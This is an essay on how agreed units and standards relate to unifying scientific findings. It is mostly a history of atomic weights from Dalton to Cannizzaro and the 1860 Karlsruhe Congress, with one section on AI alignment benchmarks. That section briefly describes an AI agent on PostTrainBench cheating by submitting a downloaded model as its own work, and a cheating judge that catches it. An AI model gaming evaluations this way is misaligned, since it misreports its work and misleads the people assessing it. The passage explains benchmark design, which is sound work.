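# Standard units and agreed measurements as preconditions for unifying scientific findings

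## Units, standards and the claim that agreement must come first

Measurement gives a property a number by comparing it with a reference. A table is 1.2 metres long because its length is 1.2 times the length that people have agreed to call a metre. Scientists rely on such agreements to compare results from different laboratories, but have sometimes had to work without them. Chemists had no common scale for atomic weights when they met at Karlsruhe in 1860. Telegraph engineers and physicists measured electrical resistance against different wires until a committee of the British Association fixed the unit that became the ohm. People in both fields had many careful results that they could not combine, and some researchers in artificial intelligence now describe their field in similar terms.

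A field may have to agree on its measurements before its findings can be unified. The order could also be the reverse, with scientists able to agree on a measure only once they roughly agree about what they are measuring. Everyday talk of "common units" is too vague to settle which comes first, because someone who complains that a field lacks common units may mean any of several different problems.

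### Quantity, unit and standard

A quantity is the property that someone measures, such as length, resistance or the weight of an atom. ISO's *Quantities and units*, the opening chapter of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement), requires that the property have "a magnitude that can be expressed as a number and a reference". The reference is usually a unit, which is the amount of the quantity that people count as one. Writing Q for the quantity, {Q} for the number and [Q] for the unit gives

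Q = {Q} × [Q]

A mass of 5.7 kilograms can also be written as 5,700 grams. The number is a thousand times larger because the unit is a thousand times smaller, but the mass is the same. Anyone who knows the ratio of the two units, called the conversion factor, can convert between them without measuring the object again.

A unit is an idea, and a standard is the object or procedure that makes it available in practice. The examples in JCGM's *measurement standard*, an entry by the joint committee that maintains the vocabulary, include a 100-ohm resistor with an uncertainty of one millionth of an ohm and a one-kilogram weight with an uncertainty of three micrograms. English also uses "standard" for a written rule or specification, while French has two words, *norme* for the rule and *étalon* for the thing one measures against. Here, "standard" means *étalon* unless otherwise stated.

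Defining a unit means stating what amount counts as one, while realising it means building something that delivers that amount. For a long time a single object did both. Until 1960 the metre was the length of a particular metal bar, so the bar was a metre long by definition, whatever happened to it. NIST, the American metrology institute, points out in its edition of the official brochure on the International System of Units that such objects can be lost, damaged or altered. A definition based on a constant of nature avoids this problem. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by setting the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m²/s. This definition does not include a method for producing a one-kilogram mass, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes realising the unit as heavily dependent on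 theory.

A laboratory can also take a middle route, which JCGM calls reproduction, by building its standard on a physical phenomenon that repeats very exactly instead of starting from the unit's definition. Laboratories do this for the ohm with the quantum Hall effect, in which the resistance of a very cold, thin conductor in a strong magnetic field settles at sharply fixed values.

Once a unit is no longer defined by a single object, any laboratory can realise it independently. This is convenient, but two laboratories can follow the same definition and still produce standards that disagree.

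### Three obstacles to comparing two results

Suppose two people measure the same shelf, and one reports 31.5 inches while the other reports 80 centimetres. They have measured the same quantity in different units, and a known factor converts one number to the other. An inch is 2.54 centimetres, so 31.5 inches is 80.01 centimetres, and the two people agree. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, treats the choice between inch and metre as a matter of human consensus that no fact about nature could settle. Some conversions take more than a factor, but the rule is just as exact. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, one multiplies by 9/5 and then adds 32. The danger is in leaving out the unit, since a reader who finds only the number 80 in a notebook cannot tell which conversion to apply.

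Suppose instead that both people have metre rules, but one rule is warped so that its hundred marked centimetres span only 99. The person with the sound rule reads 80.0 centimetres and the other reads 80.8. Their unit has the same name, but their standards, the objects they measure against, differ by an amount neither person knows. Nothing in the two reports shows that a rule is at fault, so a reader who had not seen the shelf might reasonably conclude that there were two shelves.

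Laying one rule against the other gives the conversion factor, which cannot be looked up. Once the factor is known, the warped rule does no more harm than a rule marked in inches. A real warp may be worse at one end than the other, so one comparison at one point may not be enough. Under JCGM's *metrological traceability*, a comparison of two standards counts as a calibration if its purpose is to check one of them and, if necessary, correct it. Metrologists link calibrations into chains, calibrating each instrument against a better one until they reach a common reference. Under JCGM's *metrological comparability of measurement results*, two results for the same kind of quantity are comparable when their chains end at the same reference. That is why one can compare the distance from the Earth to the Moon with the distance from Paris to London, although no single instrument could measure both.

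The remaining obstacle, a difference of quantity, is harder to see and harder to remove. It arises when results share a name but measure different properties, so no conversion factor exists. Suppose two gyms each give their clients a "fitness score" out of 100, one based on how much a client can lift and the other on how long a client can keep running. If a client of each gym scores 70, the matching scores are arguably worse than different ones, because people may conclude that the two clients are equally fit. Someone could test a few hundred people on both scales and find that good lifters tend to be fair runners. One score could then be used to roughly predict the other, but the prediction would be based on the people in that sample and might fail for a club of marathon runners.

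Agreeing on a unit does not ensure that people are measuring the same quantity. Physicists measure both heat capacity and entropy in joules per kelvin, but ISO notes that the two are generally not considered quantities of the same kind. ISO also concedes that the division of quantities into kinds is "to some extent arbitrary", so competent people will sometimes disagree about whether they are dealing with one quantity or two.

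When a procedure defines a quantity, it can be hard to tell a difference of standard from a difference of quantity. Hardness is an example. To find the Rockwell C hardness of a piece of steel, a technician presses a diamond cone into it under a load of 150 kilograms and reads a number from the depth of the dent. The procedure itself serves as the reference, because hardness has no unit. ISO classes such quantities as ordinal, meaning that their order is meaningful but their differences and ratios are not. Steel that scores 40 is harder than steel that scores 20, but not twice as hard. If a second laboratory uses a different load, it could be testing the same hardness incorrectly or a different hardness correctly.

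All of these cases look alike on paper, as two numbers that somebody would like to compare, but the remedies have little in common. Inches can be converted by multiplication, and people with warped rulers can meet to agree on a standard. The gyms have to decide what fitness is, and for a scientific quantity that decision may have to wait for a theory.

### Three versions of the precondition claim

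Here, findings count as unified when results from separate groups can support or contradict a single general account. The claim that unification requires agreed measurement has a strong version, a mild version and a version that reverses the order.

The strong version of the claim is that scientists cannot unify their findings until they agree on measurements. Supporting it would require historical examples of fields that made no progress toward unification while their measurements differed, and then advanced once scientists agreed on how to measure. A single science that unified its results while its members still disagreed about how to measure them would refute it.

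If "agreement" means a shared unit, the strong version of the claim that agreement must come first looks false even without historical evidence. Two laboratories can each use a rod of any length as a private unit. Both can find that doubling the length of a pendulum multiplies the time of its swing by about 1.41, the square root of two, and they can compare that result without knowing anything about each other's rods. In replies to comments published by BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, the people revising the metrology vocabulary note that one can establish that "this length is twice that length" with no agreed reference at all. The draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), accordingly defines quantities by the kinds of comparison they allow, such as ratios and differences. The two laboratories do still need the same idea of what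 length is, so the strong version is more plausible as a claim about quantities than as a claim about units.

The mild version of the claim is that agreement helps a field but isn't necessary. Evidence for it would be a science whose results had begun to fit together before the agreement and then did so faster, or with less labour, afterwards. Stronger evidence would come from comparing people who adopted the common measure with those who held out over the same years. If the holdouts kept up, the agreement was little more than a convenience.

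The inverted version makes agreement a product of unification. It predicts that scientists will use a theory they already accept to choose among rival measures and correct their measurements. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought in 1961 that this was the normal order. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available, and chemists learned to improve those measurements by assuming the law was true.

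What people could already do before the agreement, and the reasons they gave for accepting it, are better evidence for deciding between the versions than dates alone. If a successful theory came ten years after a common unit, that would fit all the versions, and it would also fit a story in which some outside pressure, such as commercial demand, produced both. There may also be no clear "before" to find. Tal describes a view due to the philosopher Hasok Chang, on which people start with a crude notion of hot and cold, build instruments on it, use the instruments to sharpen the notion, and then build better instruments. If measurement and theory develop together like this, the strong version and the inverted one may each describe part of the same cycle.

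Nor does a single answer have to cover every obstacle. Agreement could be dispensable where only units differ and indispensable where quantities do.

### Alignment research and what goes into a benchmark score

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit groups all do it, and much of their evidence consists of scores on tests that individual groups have designed. People call the results scattered because scores with the same name often cannot be compared. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 tests of AI safety, a field that includes alignment, and concluded that the field suffers from fragmentation rather than scarcity, because labels such as "accuracy" and "safety score" are applied to different ways of deciding what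 counts as safe. Solanke admits that the case is qualitative, and the mismatches have not yet been fully counted. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, drew a similar lesson from a meeting of nearly 200 people in July 2026. In *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), it found the field short of two things that engineers in other fields have in plenty, trustworthy measurements and "standards you can hold a system to". "Standards" here means rules (*normes* in French), so a measurement standard (*étalon*) would relieve only the shortage of trustworthy measurements.

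Researchers usually compare AI models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain 100 requests for help with something harmful, which a good model should refuse. A model's score depends on four things.

Stephan Rabanser of Princeton told the Seoul workshop that rewording a request still causes errors in current models, so two benchmarks that cover identical topics can give different scores because of their wording.

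Results also depend on the metric, the rule that turns the model's behaviour into a reported number. Suppose that, for every request, each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. One group reports the share of attempts that succeed, which is expected to be 5 per cent. Another group tries each request ten times and reports the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, which is expected to be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Both groups could correctly call their result an "attack success rate".

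A judge, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success or a failure. A program that searches for the words "I can't help with that" will pass an answer that opens with those words and then gives the instructions anyway, a mistake an attentive human reader would not make. The choice of judge matters a great deal in PostTrainBench, a benchmark on which an AI agent must train a basic model into a better one, because an agent can cheat by downloading a finished model and submitting it as its own work. The benchmark therefore includes a judge that looks for cheating, and any run it flags earns only the score of the untrained model instead of the high score it would otherwise receive.

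The last item is the model version, which is one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) together with the settings and software under which it runs. A product name alone does not specify all of these. At the Seoul workshop, Noam Brown of OpenAI gave the example of GPT-5.5, which scored 82 per cent on a cybersecurity test against 79 per cent for its predecessor, although the improvement in use was large. The older model had used more thinking time before it answered, and Brown's plot of the scores against thinking time showed the real gap.

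Benchmark scores can differ for any of the reasons that everyday measurements do. If one group reports 5 per cent failures and another reports 95 per cent refusals, the difference is one of unit, and subtracting either figure from 100 removes it. If two judges have the same instructions but one is stricter, the difference is one of standard, which researchers can estimate by giving both judges the same answers. The rate of refusing harmful requests and the rate of refusing harmless ones are different quantities, even if both are called "refusal rate". If the groups tested different versions of a model, they may have measured the same quantity in the same way, but on different systems.

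## Atomic weights from Dalton to Cannizzaro, 1808–1858

In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that each chemical element consists of its own kind of atom, and that atoms of different elements join in simple ratios, such as one to one or one to two, to make compounds. This explained why a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by weight. It also led chemists to try to work out the relative weights of atoms, such as how many times heavier an oxygen atom was than a hydrogen atom. They could not weigh single atoms, and they published rival answers for the next fifty years. Although they had good balances and could convert one another's units, their answers differed by factors of two, three and four.

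### Dalton's circle

When hydrogen burns, 1 gram of it combines with 8 grams of oxygen to make water. (Dalton's own figure was nearly 7.) If each particle of water contains one hydrogen atom and one oxygen atom (HO in modern notation), there are as many atoms in the 1 gram as in the 8 grams, so an oxygen atom is 8 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If each particle instead contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom (H₂O), the gram of hydrogen contains twice as many atoms as the 8 grams of oxygen, so an oxygen atom is 16 times as heavy. The weighings fit both formulas. In general, if water has *a* atoms of hydrogen for every *b* atoms of oxygen, the atomic weight of oxygen is 8*a*/*b*, and the experiment gives neither *a* nor *b*.

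Dalton needed the atomic weights to work out a compound's formula, but he needed the formula to work out the atomic weights. Norton calls this an evidential circle in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. More weighing could not break it. Chang's chapter *HO or H2O?* (2012) describes how to turn any consistent set of weights and formulas into a rival set by halving the weight of one element and doubling the number of its atoms in every formula. If oxygen's weight is changed from 16 to 8, water becomes H₂O₂ and carbon dioxide becomes CO₄, but the composition of every compound still matches chemists' analyses.

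Dalton tried to break the circle between formulas and atomic weights with a rule of simplicity. If chemists knew only one compound of two elements, they should presume that it contained one atom of each. If they knew two, they should presume that the atoms combined one-to-one in one compound and one-to-two in the other. Dalton knew of only one compound of hydrogen and oxygen, so he took water to be HO. By similar reasoning he took ammonia, now written NH₃, to be NH. The rule had some basis, since it suited his mechanical picture of how atoms fit together, but it made the formula of one substance depend on which others chemists had discovered. In 1818 Louis Jacques Thénard made hydrogen peroxide, which has twice as much oxygen as water for the same weight of hydrogen. By Dalton's rule for two compounds, water could now be HO and the peroxide HO₂, giving oxygen an atomic weight of 8 relative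 to hydrogen, or water could be H₂O and the peroxide HO, giving oxygen a weight of 16. In Norton's account, chemists eventually dropped the rule because its formulas conflicted with those from several other methods, which agreed with one another.

### Gas volumes, heat and crystals

One of these methods began with the volumes of gases. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that gases combine in simple ratios by volume. For example, two litres of hydrogen and one litre of oxygen make two litres of steam at the same temperature and pressure. In 1811 the Italian physicist Amedeo Avogadro suggested that equal volumes of any gases, under the same conditions, contain equal numbers of particles. If so, two litres of hydrogen contain twice as many particles as one litre of oxygen, which suggests that water is H₂O.

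The volume of steam was a problem, however. Let a litre hold *n* particles. If the particles of oxygen are single atoms, one litre supplies *n* atoms, and these can go into at most *n* particles of water, enough to fill one litre. The experiment gives two litres. Avogadro concluded that each particle of oxygen splits between two particles of water, and so must itself contain at least two atoms. In modern terms, oxygen and hydrogen gas consist of molecules, which are groups of atoms bound together, and the reaction is

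2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O

Hydrogen and chlorine gave Avogadro a second example of molecules dividing, because one litre of each makes two litres of hydrochloric acid gas. The volumes show only that each molecule divides in two, not how many atoms it contains. André-Marie Ampère, who in 1814 published the same hypothesis as Avogadro, thought that a molecule of oxygen had four atoms.

Most chemists were unconvinced. Dalton thought that Gay-Lussac's whole-number ratios came from inaccurate experiments. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius held that atoms combine because they carry opposite electrical charges, which left nothing to hold two oxygen atoms together. He did accept that equal volumes of elementary gases contain equal numbers of particles, but he took those particles to be single atoms and would not extend the idea to compounds. He therefore reached the formula H₂O without Avogadro's molecules.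 In *Water*, a lecture on how chemists arrived at the formula, Chang (2012) remarks that a normal person might have taken the second litre of steam as a refutation of Avogadro's hypothesis. Avogadro saved it by adding a second hypothesis, and in 1811 there was little independent evidence for either.

For solid elements, Pierre Louis Dulong and Alexis Thérèse Petit proposed another method in 1819. The specific heat of a substance is the heat that warms one gram of it by one degree. Dulong and Petit suggested that every atom takes the same amount of heat, whatever the element. A gram of an element with heavy atoms contains fewer of them and should need less heat, so

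specific heat × atomic weight = constant

Their figures, rescaled to put oxygen at 16, give 0.0293 × 207.2 = 6.07 for lead, 0.0949 × 63.3 = 6.01 for copper and 0.1880 × 32.2 = 6.05 for sulphur. Salvi (2026), in *On the Birth of Modern Chemistry*, uses silver to show how to choose a formula with the law. Berzelius had found that 13.516 grams of silver combine with 1 gram of oxygen. The atomic weight of silver is then 432.5 if the oxide is AgO₂, 216.2 if it is AgO and 108.1 if it is Ag₂O. Multiplying each by silver's specific heat, 0.0557, gives 24.1, 12.0 and 6.0, and only the last is close to the values for the other elements.

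Dulong and Petit produced this regularity partly by adjusting the atomic weights. Of the thirteen elements they listed, they left only platinum and sulphur near Berzelius's weights, and they multiplied his weights for the other eleven by a simple fraction such as a half or a quarter. Still, they could choose among only a few fractions, and all thirteen products of atomic weight and specific heat fell between 5.88 and 6.13, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the law were false. But Norton notes that their weights for tellurium and cobalt are far from the modern ones. Tellurium's weight was about half the correct value, so its specific heat must have been about twice the correct value for the product to fit.

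Eilhard Mitscherlich found that compounds with similar formulas often crystallise in the same shape, a relation called isomorphism, which gave chemists another clue to atomic weights. When Berzelius revised his table of weights in 1826, the behaviour of chromium's salts persuaded him that chromium oxide had two atoms of metal to three of oxygen, not one to three, so he halved the weight of chromium from 112.6 to 56.3. The corresponding oxides of iron, manganese and aluminium had crystals of the same shape, so he gave them the same kind of formula and halved the weights of those metals too. But the law of isomorphism had exceptions, and nineteenth-century textbooks included many warnings about it.

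### Rival systems of weights and formulas

Most of the weights that Berzelius published in 1826 are close to the modern ones. Those of silver, sodium and potassium are about twice too large. The table might have become the common one, but in the same year a new set of measurements cast doubt on the whole enterprise. Jean-Baptiste Dumas, a chemist in Paris, had found a way to measure the density of vapours from substances that are solid or liquid at room temperature. He boiled a sample in a glass bulb until vapour filled it, sealed the bulb, and weighed what condensed. Dumas accepted equal numbers in equal volumes and assumed that the molecules of every element have two atoms, like hydrogen's. The density of a vapour compared with hydrogen should then equal the element's atomic weight. His results from 1826 to 1832 included these:

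| Element | Weight from vapour density | Weight from other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine | 125.5 | 126.5 |
| Mercury | 100.5 | 202.5 |
| Sulphur | 94.3 | 32.2 |
| Phosphorus | 63.6 | 31.4 |

In 1833 Marc Antoine Gaudin explained the mismatches by dropping the assumption of two atoms per molecule. He gave mercury one atom per molecule and phosphorus four, and the same reasoning gives six for sulphur vapour at the temperature Dumas used. Gaudin was right but had almost no influence. As Salvi points out, chemists had to know an element's atomic weight before they could count the atoms in its molecule, so they did not see vapour density as an independent method.

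Many chemists gave up on atoms and turned to equivalent weights, which an analyst can find without assuming a formula. In the widely used handbook of the German chemist Leopold Gmelin, the equivalent of oxygen is 8, because 8 parts of oxygen by weight combine with 1 of hydrogen. Carbon is 6, sulphur is 16 and water is HO. An element that combines with another in more than one proportion has more than one equivalent, so although equivalents seemed to be pure fact, anyone compiling a table with a single figure for each element had to choose between them, and the table did not show that choice.

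Meanwhile, organic chemists had formulas twice the size of everyone else's. Justus von Liebig found the weights of organic acids from their silver salts, taking as one unit of acid the amount that combined with one unit of silver oxide. He used Berzelius's formula for the oxide, AgO, in which silver was 216, twice the modern value, so the weight of each acid was doubled as well. With carbon at 12 and oxygen at 16, acetic acid weighed 120 and was C₄H₈O₄, instead of the modern 60 and C₂H₄O₂.

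Charles Gerhardt noticed what this did to reactions. When organic chemists heated benzoic acid with lime, they described the result as

C₁₄H₁₂O₄ → C₁₂H₁₂ + C₂O₄

in which the products are benzene and carbon dioxide. However many reactions of this kind Gerhardt examined, the carbon dioxide never came in amounts smaller than C₂O₄, nor the water in amounts smaller than H₄O₂. Inorganic chemists wrote the same two substances as CO₂ and H₂O. In 1843 he argued that chemists must either double the inorganic formulas or halve the organic ones, and he recommended halving. Gerhardt's aim was consistency, and he did not rest the case on Avogadro. Only some chemists followed him. By the middle of the century most in England and Germany were using equivalents, so one substance could have several formulas depending on who was writing.

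Chang tabulates several of the competing systems. Four of them are below, with Gerhardt's formula for water as he revised it.

| System | Hydrogen | Oxygen | Carbon | Silver | Water | Silver oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmelin | 1 | 8 | 6 | 108 | HO | AgO |
| Dumas, 1828 | 1 | 16 | 6 | 216 | H₂O | AgO |
| Berzelius, 1826 | 1 | 16 | 12 | 216 | H₂O | AgO |
| Gerhardt | 1 | 16 | 12 | 108 | H₂O | Ag₂O |

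Every row gives 8 grams of oxygen to 1 gram of hydrogen in water and 13.5 grams of silver to 1 gram of oxygen in silver oxide, so an analyst could use any row without finding a contradiction.

The best-known sign of the confusion is in August Kekulé's textbook of organic chemistry, whose first volume is dated 1861. Kekulé listed nineteen formulas for acetic acid. Most of them contain the same atoms, grouped in different ways to suit rival theories of how the molecule holds together, so a common table of atomic weights would not have shortened the list much.

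Chemistry still progressed during this period. *HO or H2O?* identifies at least five systems of atomic chemistry, each with its own aims and methods, and finds that all of them flourished. Some chemists worked only with combining weights and assumed nothing else about atoms, which was enough for analysing substances. Berzelius and his followers ranked the elements by whether they appeared at the positive or the negative electrode when an electric current split their compounds, and so could explain why elements combine. Chemists who followed Avogadro's approach used volumes as well as weights to try to find the real properties of atoms and molecules. Dumas later led a group of organic chemists who sorted compounds into types modelled on simple substances such as water and ammonia, according to which parts could replace which, and could use the scheme to predict new compounds. A fifth group,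 often inspired by the study of crystals, tried to work out how atoms are arranged in space.

This diversity of systems counts against the claim that a science cannot advance without common measures. It is weaker evidence against the strong version of the precondition claim, which is about unification. Chemists who used different systems borrowed from one another, but in the 1840s they had no single account that they could test against all their formulas.

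### Cannizzaro's method

In 1858 Stanislao Cannizzaro, who taught chemistry in Genoa, published an outline of his lectures in an Italian journal as a letter to a friend. He started from Avogadro's hypothesis, applied it to both elements and compounds, and assumed nothing about how many atoms a molecule contains. The outline became well known only after a colleague handed out copies at Karlsruhe in 1860.

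If equal volumes of gases hold equal numbers of molecules, a gas that is twice as dense as another has molecules that are twice as heavy. Cannizzaro could therefore find the weight of a gas's molecule from its density without knowing its formula, which avoided the circularity in Dalton's method. He set the density of hydrogen at 2, so his unit was the weight of half a hydrogen molecule. To convert a density measured against air, he multiplied it by 28.87. Steam is about 0.623 times as dense as air, so a molecule of water weighs 18.

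The next step was to split this weight among the elements. Analysis shows that water is one-ninth hydrogen and eight-ninths oxygen by weight, so the 18 divides into 2 of hydrogen and 16 of oxygen. Cannizzaro did the same for more than thirty substances, including these:

| Substance | Density (hydrogen = 2) | Share of each element |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 2 | 2 hydrogen |
| Oxygen | 32 | 32 oxygen |
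| Chlorine | 71 | 71 chlorine |
| Mercury vapour | 200 | 200 mercury |
| Water | 18 | 2 hydrogen, 16 oxygen |
| Hydrochloric acid | 36.5 | 1 hydrogen, 35.5 chlorine |
| Calomel | 235.5 | 35.5 chlorine, 200 mercury |
| Corrosive sublimate | 271 | 71 chlorine, 200 mercury |

Cannizzaro then told his students to compare the shares of a single element across substances. Hydrogen appears as 2, 2 and 1, chlorine as 71, 35.5, 35.5 and 71, and oxygen as 32 and 16. For each element, all the shares are whole multiples of the smallest. Cannizzaro argued that an amount that only ever appears whole should be called an atom, which gives atomic weights of 1 for hydrogen, 35.5 for chlorine and 16 for oxygen. Dividing each share by the element's atomic weight gives the formulas H₂ for hydrogen gas, Cl₂ for chlorine, HCl for hydrochloric acid and H₂O for water.

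The method works even for an element that nobody can turn into a gas. Cannizzaro had no vapour density for carbon, but many carbon compounds are gases or boil easily. The weight of carbon in a molecule is 12 in carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and marsh gas (methane), 24 in ethylene and 48 in ether, so the atomic weight is 12. The atomic weight can still be right if the atoms in one molecule are miscounted. Cannizzaro believed, on poor data, that ozone had a density of 128 and thus eight atoms of oxygen, when it has three. Since 128 is a multiple of 16, this did not change his atomic weight for oxygen.

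The argument has a gap, however, because the smallest share found so far may not be the smallest there is. If someone discovered a gas with 6 units of carbon per molecule, the atomic weight of carbon would have to be lowered to 6 or less. Cannizzaro therefore wanted to compare all or most of the molecules that contain an element. Chemists had many such molecules to compare for carbon but few for mercury.

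Many chemists put the atomic weight of mercury at 100. Mercury forms two chlorides, then called calomel and corrosive sublimate. For every 35.5 grams of chlorine, calomel contains 200 grams of mercury and corrosive sublimate contains 100. With mercury at 100, calomel was Hg₂Cl and corrosive sublimate was HgCl, so the two compounds differed in their mercury. Vapour densities showed that equal volumes of the two vapours contain the same amount of mercury, 200 units, while the chlorine doubles from 35.5 units in calomel to 71 in corrosive sublimate. Cannizzaro therefore put mercury at 200 and wrote calomel as HgCl and corrosive sublimate as HgCl₂.

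To check mercury's atomic weight of 200, Cannizzaro used specific heats. Specific heat times atomic weight is 0.08432 × 80 = 6.75 for solid bromine, 0.05412 × 127 = 6.87 for iodine, and 0.03241 × 200 = 6.48 for solid mercury. An atomic weight of 100 would have given mercury a value of 3.24, less than half that of the other two.

Compounds gave the same result. Cannizzaro assumed that an atom takes up as much heat in a compound as it does on its own, so a molecule's weight times its specific heat, divided by its number of atoms, should equal the same constant. Calomel gives 235.5 × 0.05205 ÷ 2 = 6.13, and corrosive sublimate gives 271 × 0.06889 ÷ 3 = 6.22. The old formulas would have given 4.09 and 4.67, which differ from each other and from the value for the elements.

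Free mercury vapour also has a density of 200, so its molecule is a single atom, as Gaudin had thought. Dumas had found an atomic weight of 100.5 because he assumed two atoms per molecule. Gerhardt had made the same assumption about every metal, and Cannizzaro criticised him for applying Avogadro's hypothesis in some places and ignoring it in others.

For metals such as silver, which had no chloride of known vapour density, Cannizzaro relied on specific heats and on analogy with mercury. He gave silver an atomic weight of 108, since multiplying this by its specific heat gave 0.05701 × 108 = 6.16, and this removed the reason for Liebig's doubled acids. Cannizzaro acknowledged that such evidence was weaker, and he declined to say how many atoms a molecule of copper contained until someone measured the density of copper vapour.

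### How far the hypothesis supported itself

Everything in Cannizzaro's table depends on Avogadro's hypothesis, and part of his case for the hypothesis was that the table came out so well. Norton compares this reasoning to an arch, in which each side holds up the other, though it may look like a circle, as Dalton's was. Given the gas densities, one can start from hydrogen and chlorine molecules having two atoms each and deduce that hydrochloric acid is HCl, or start from HCl and deduce the two atoms. The data also contain more than Cannizzaro needed. Anyone who leaves out iodine and its compounds still gets the same weights for the other elements, and when the iodine compounds go back in, the share of hydrogen in them is a multiple of 1, as those weights require.

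Dalton's reasoning was circular. Any formula he assumed for water gave a matching atomic weight for oxygen, and he had no additional measurements that could show the formula was wrong. Many measurements could have contradicted Cannizzaro's system. The clearest example is the specific heat of mercury, which does not depend on the behaviour of gases and could easily have implied an atomic weight of 100 instead of 200.

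There was help from physics too. In the 1850s physicists were developing the kinetic theory, in which the pressure of a gas comes from molecules striking the walls of its container. Take two gases with equal volumes and pressures. If *n* is the number of molecules, *m* the weight of each and *v*² the average square of their speeds, the theory gives

*n*₁*m*₁*v*₁² = *n*₂*m*₂*v*₂²

If molecules at the same temperature also have the same average energy of motion, then *m*₁*v*₁² = *m*₂*v*₂², so *n*₁ = *n*₂, which is Avogadro's hypothesis. Cannizzaro cited the physicist Rudolf Clausius in support of it. But Clausius had argued in the opposite direction in 1857, assuming equal numbers of molecules, partly on chemical grounds, and deducing equal energies. Andrew Meldrum objected in 1904 that this left two hypotheses, either of which proves the other. He was right about that derivation, but independent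 support came from James Clerk Maxwell, who tried in 1860 to derive the equal energies from the mechanics of collisions, and from the chemical evidence that Cannizzaro had already collected.

Cannizzaro's formula for calomel, HgCl, was wrong. Calomel is Hg₂Cl₂, and when heated above 400 °C it gives off a mixture of mercury and corrosive sublimate (HgCl₂). The densities of these two vapors on his scale, 200 and 271, average 235.5, exactly the density he had attributed to HgCl. His atomic weight for mercury still held because much other evidence supported it.

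### Why converting units would not have helped

Chemists also used different units for atomic weight, but this caused little trouble because a single factor converts a whole table from one scale to another. Berzelius set oxygen at 100, William Hyde Wollaston set it at 10, and Dulong and Petit set it at 1. For instance, hydrogen was 6.24 on Berzelius's scale, and multiplying by 0.16 gives 1.00 on a scale where oxygen is 16. Cannizzaro made the same point to his students by asking them to suppose that half a molecule of hydrogen weighs a millionth of a milligram, which turned every number in the table into a definite weight. Once they saw that the comparisons held whatever the figure was, he told them that the real weight was unknown.

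No single factor converts Gmelin's table into Cannizzaro's, because the values for hydrogen, chlorine and silver stay the same while those for oxygen, carbon and sulphur double. One could use a separate factor for each element, but only after finding the atomic weights by other means. Even then, this would not work for mercury, which has one atomic weight, 200, but two equivalents, 200 in calomel and 100 in corrosive sublimate. An equivalent is a different quantity from an atomic weight because it depends on how many atoms of hydrogen or chlorine an atom can combine with or replace, as well as on the atom's weight.

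Dumas's vapour densities measured a third quantity, half the weight of a molecule, which equals the weight of an atom only if the molecule has two atoms. Iodine molecules do have two, so his figure for iodine agreed with everyone else's and made the method look sound.

Some of the disagreement came from factual error. Berzelius and Cannizzaro were both trying to find the weight of a silver atom, but Berzelius got 216 and Cannizzaro got 108 because Berzelius had the wrong formula for silver oxide.

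Avogadro's hypothesis, applied consistently, let chemists distinguish methods that gave the weight of a molecule, the weight of an atom or the weight that replaces a unit of hydrogen, and work out how the three were related. They did not have to repeat the old analyses. Berzelius had measured combining weights so accurately that, as Salvi observes, his atomic weights differ from the modern ones by factors that are small whole numbers or simple fractions, so correcting a formula was enough to correct the weight. Chemists had lacked a theory that identified which quantity each of them was measuring, and a shared unit could not have made up for that. This fits the inverted version of the precondition claim better than the strong one.

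Whether the gas hypothesis deserves the credit is disputed. *HO or H2O?* argues that the consensus on H₂O came mainly from counting atoms in substitution reactions, rather than from Cannizzaro's revival of Avogadro. Alexander Williamson, for example, treated alcohol as water in which an ethyl group (C₂H₅) has replaced half the hydrogen, and ether as water in which ethyl has replaced all of it. If a water molecule had only one hydrogen atom, half its hydrogen could not be replaced. No substitution replaced half the oxygen, which was a reason to treat all 16 units of it as one atom. This reasoning doesn't require measuring gas density. According to Norton, the historian Alan Chalmers also thinks that Cannizzaro's achievement is overrated and that it drew on the work of the organic chemists.

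Cannizzaro would have conceded part of this, since his lectures cited the work of Gerhardt, Williamson and others as confirmation of Avogadro's hypothesis. The substitution argument was probably stronger for organic compounds, but it helped little with mercury or silver, for which chemists relied mainly on gas densities and specific heats. On either account, chemists had a reason to choose one table of weights over another because they had first found a way to count atoms.

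## The Karlsruhe Congress of 1860 and the slow adoption of common atomic weights

In the autumn of 1859 August Kekulé, who taught chemistry in Ghent, began asking colleagues to support an international meeting of chemists. Karl Weltzien of Karlsruhe and Adolphe Wurtz of Paris joined him, and the following summer they sent out an invitation bearing the names of 45 well-known chemists. It proposed discussing words such as "atom", "molecule" and "equivalent", chemical formulas, and a uniform notation. About 140 chemists met in Karlsruhe for three days from 3 September 1860, including only 20 of the 45 named on the invitation. *Account of the Sessions of the International Congress of Chemists in Karlsruhe* (Wurtz, 1929) is the fullest record. It consists of the minutes Wurtz took as one of the secretaries, which a biographer of Kekulé printed long after Wurtz's death.

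The organisers wrote in the invitation that the assembly could not pass resolutions "by which everyone must abide", and that they did not expect it to reconcile all opinions at once. They hoped free discussion would clear up some misunderstandings and make later agreement easier. In his opening speech Weltzien complained that chemists' theories and symbols had diverged more than was good for mutual understanding, and especially for teaching.

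The assembly appointed a commission to draft its questions in private. Otto Linné Erdmann of Leipzig asked everyone to keep to questions of form rather than doctrine. The commission nevertheless began with a doctrinal question, the meaning of "molecule".

### Two ways to find a molecule

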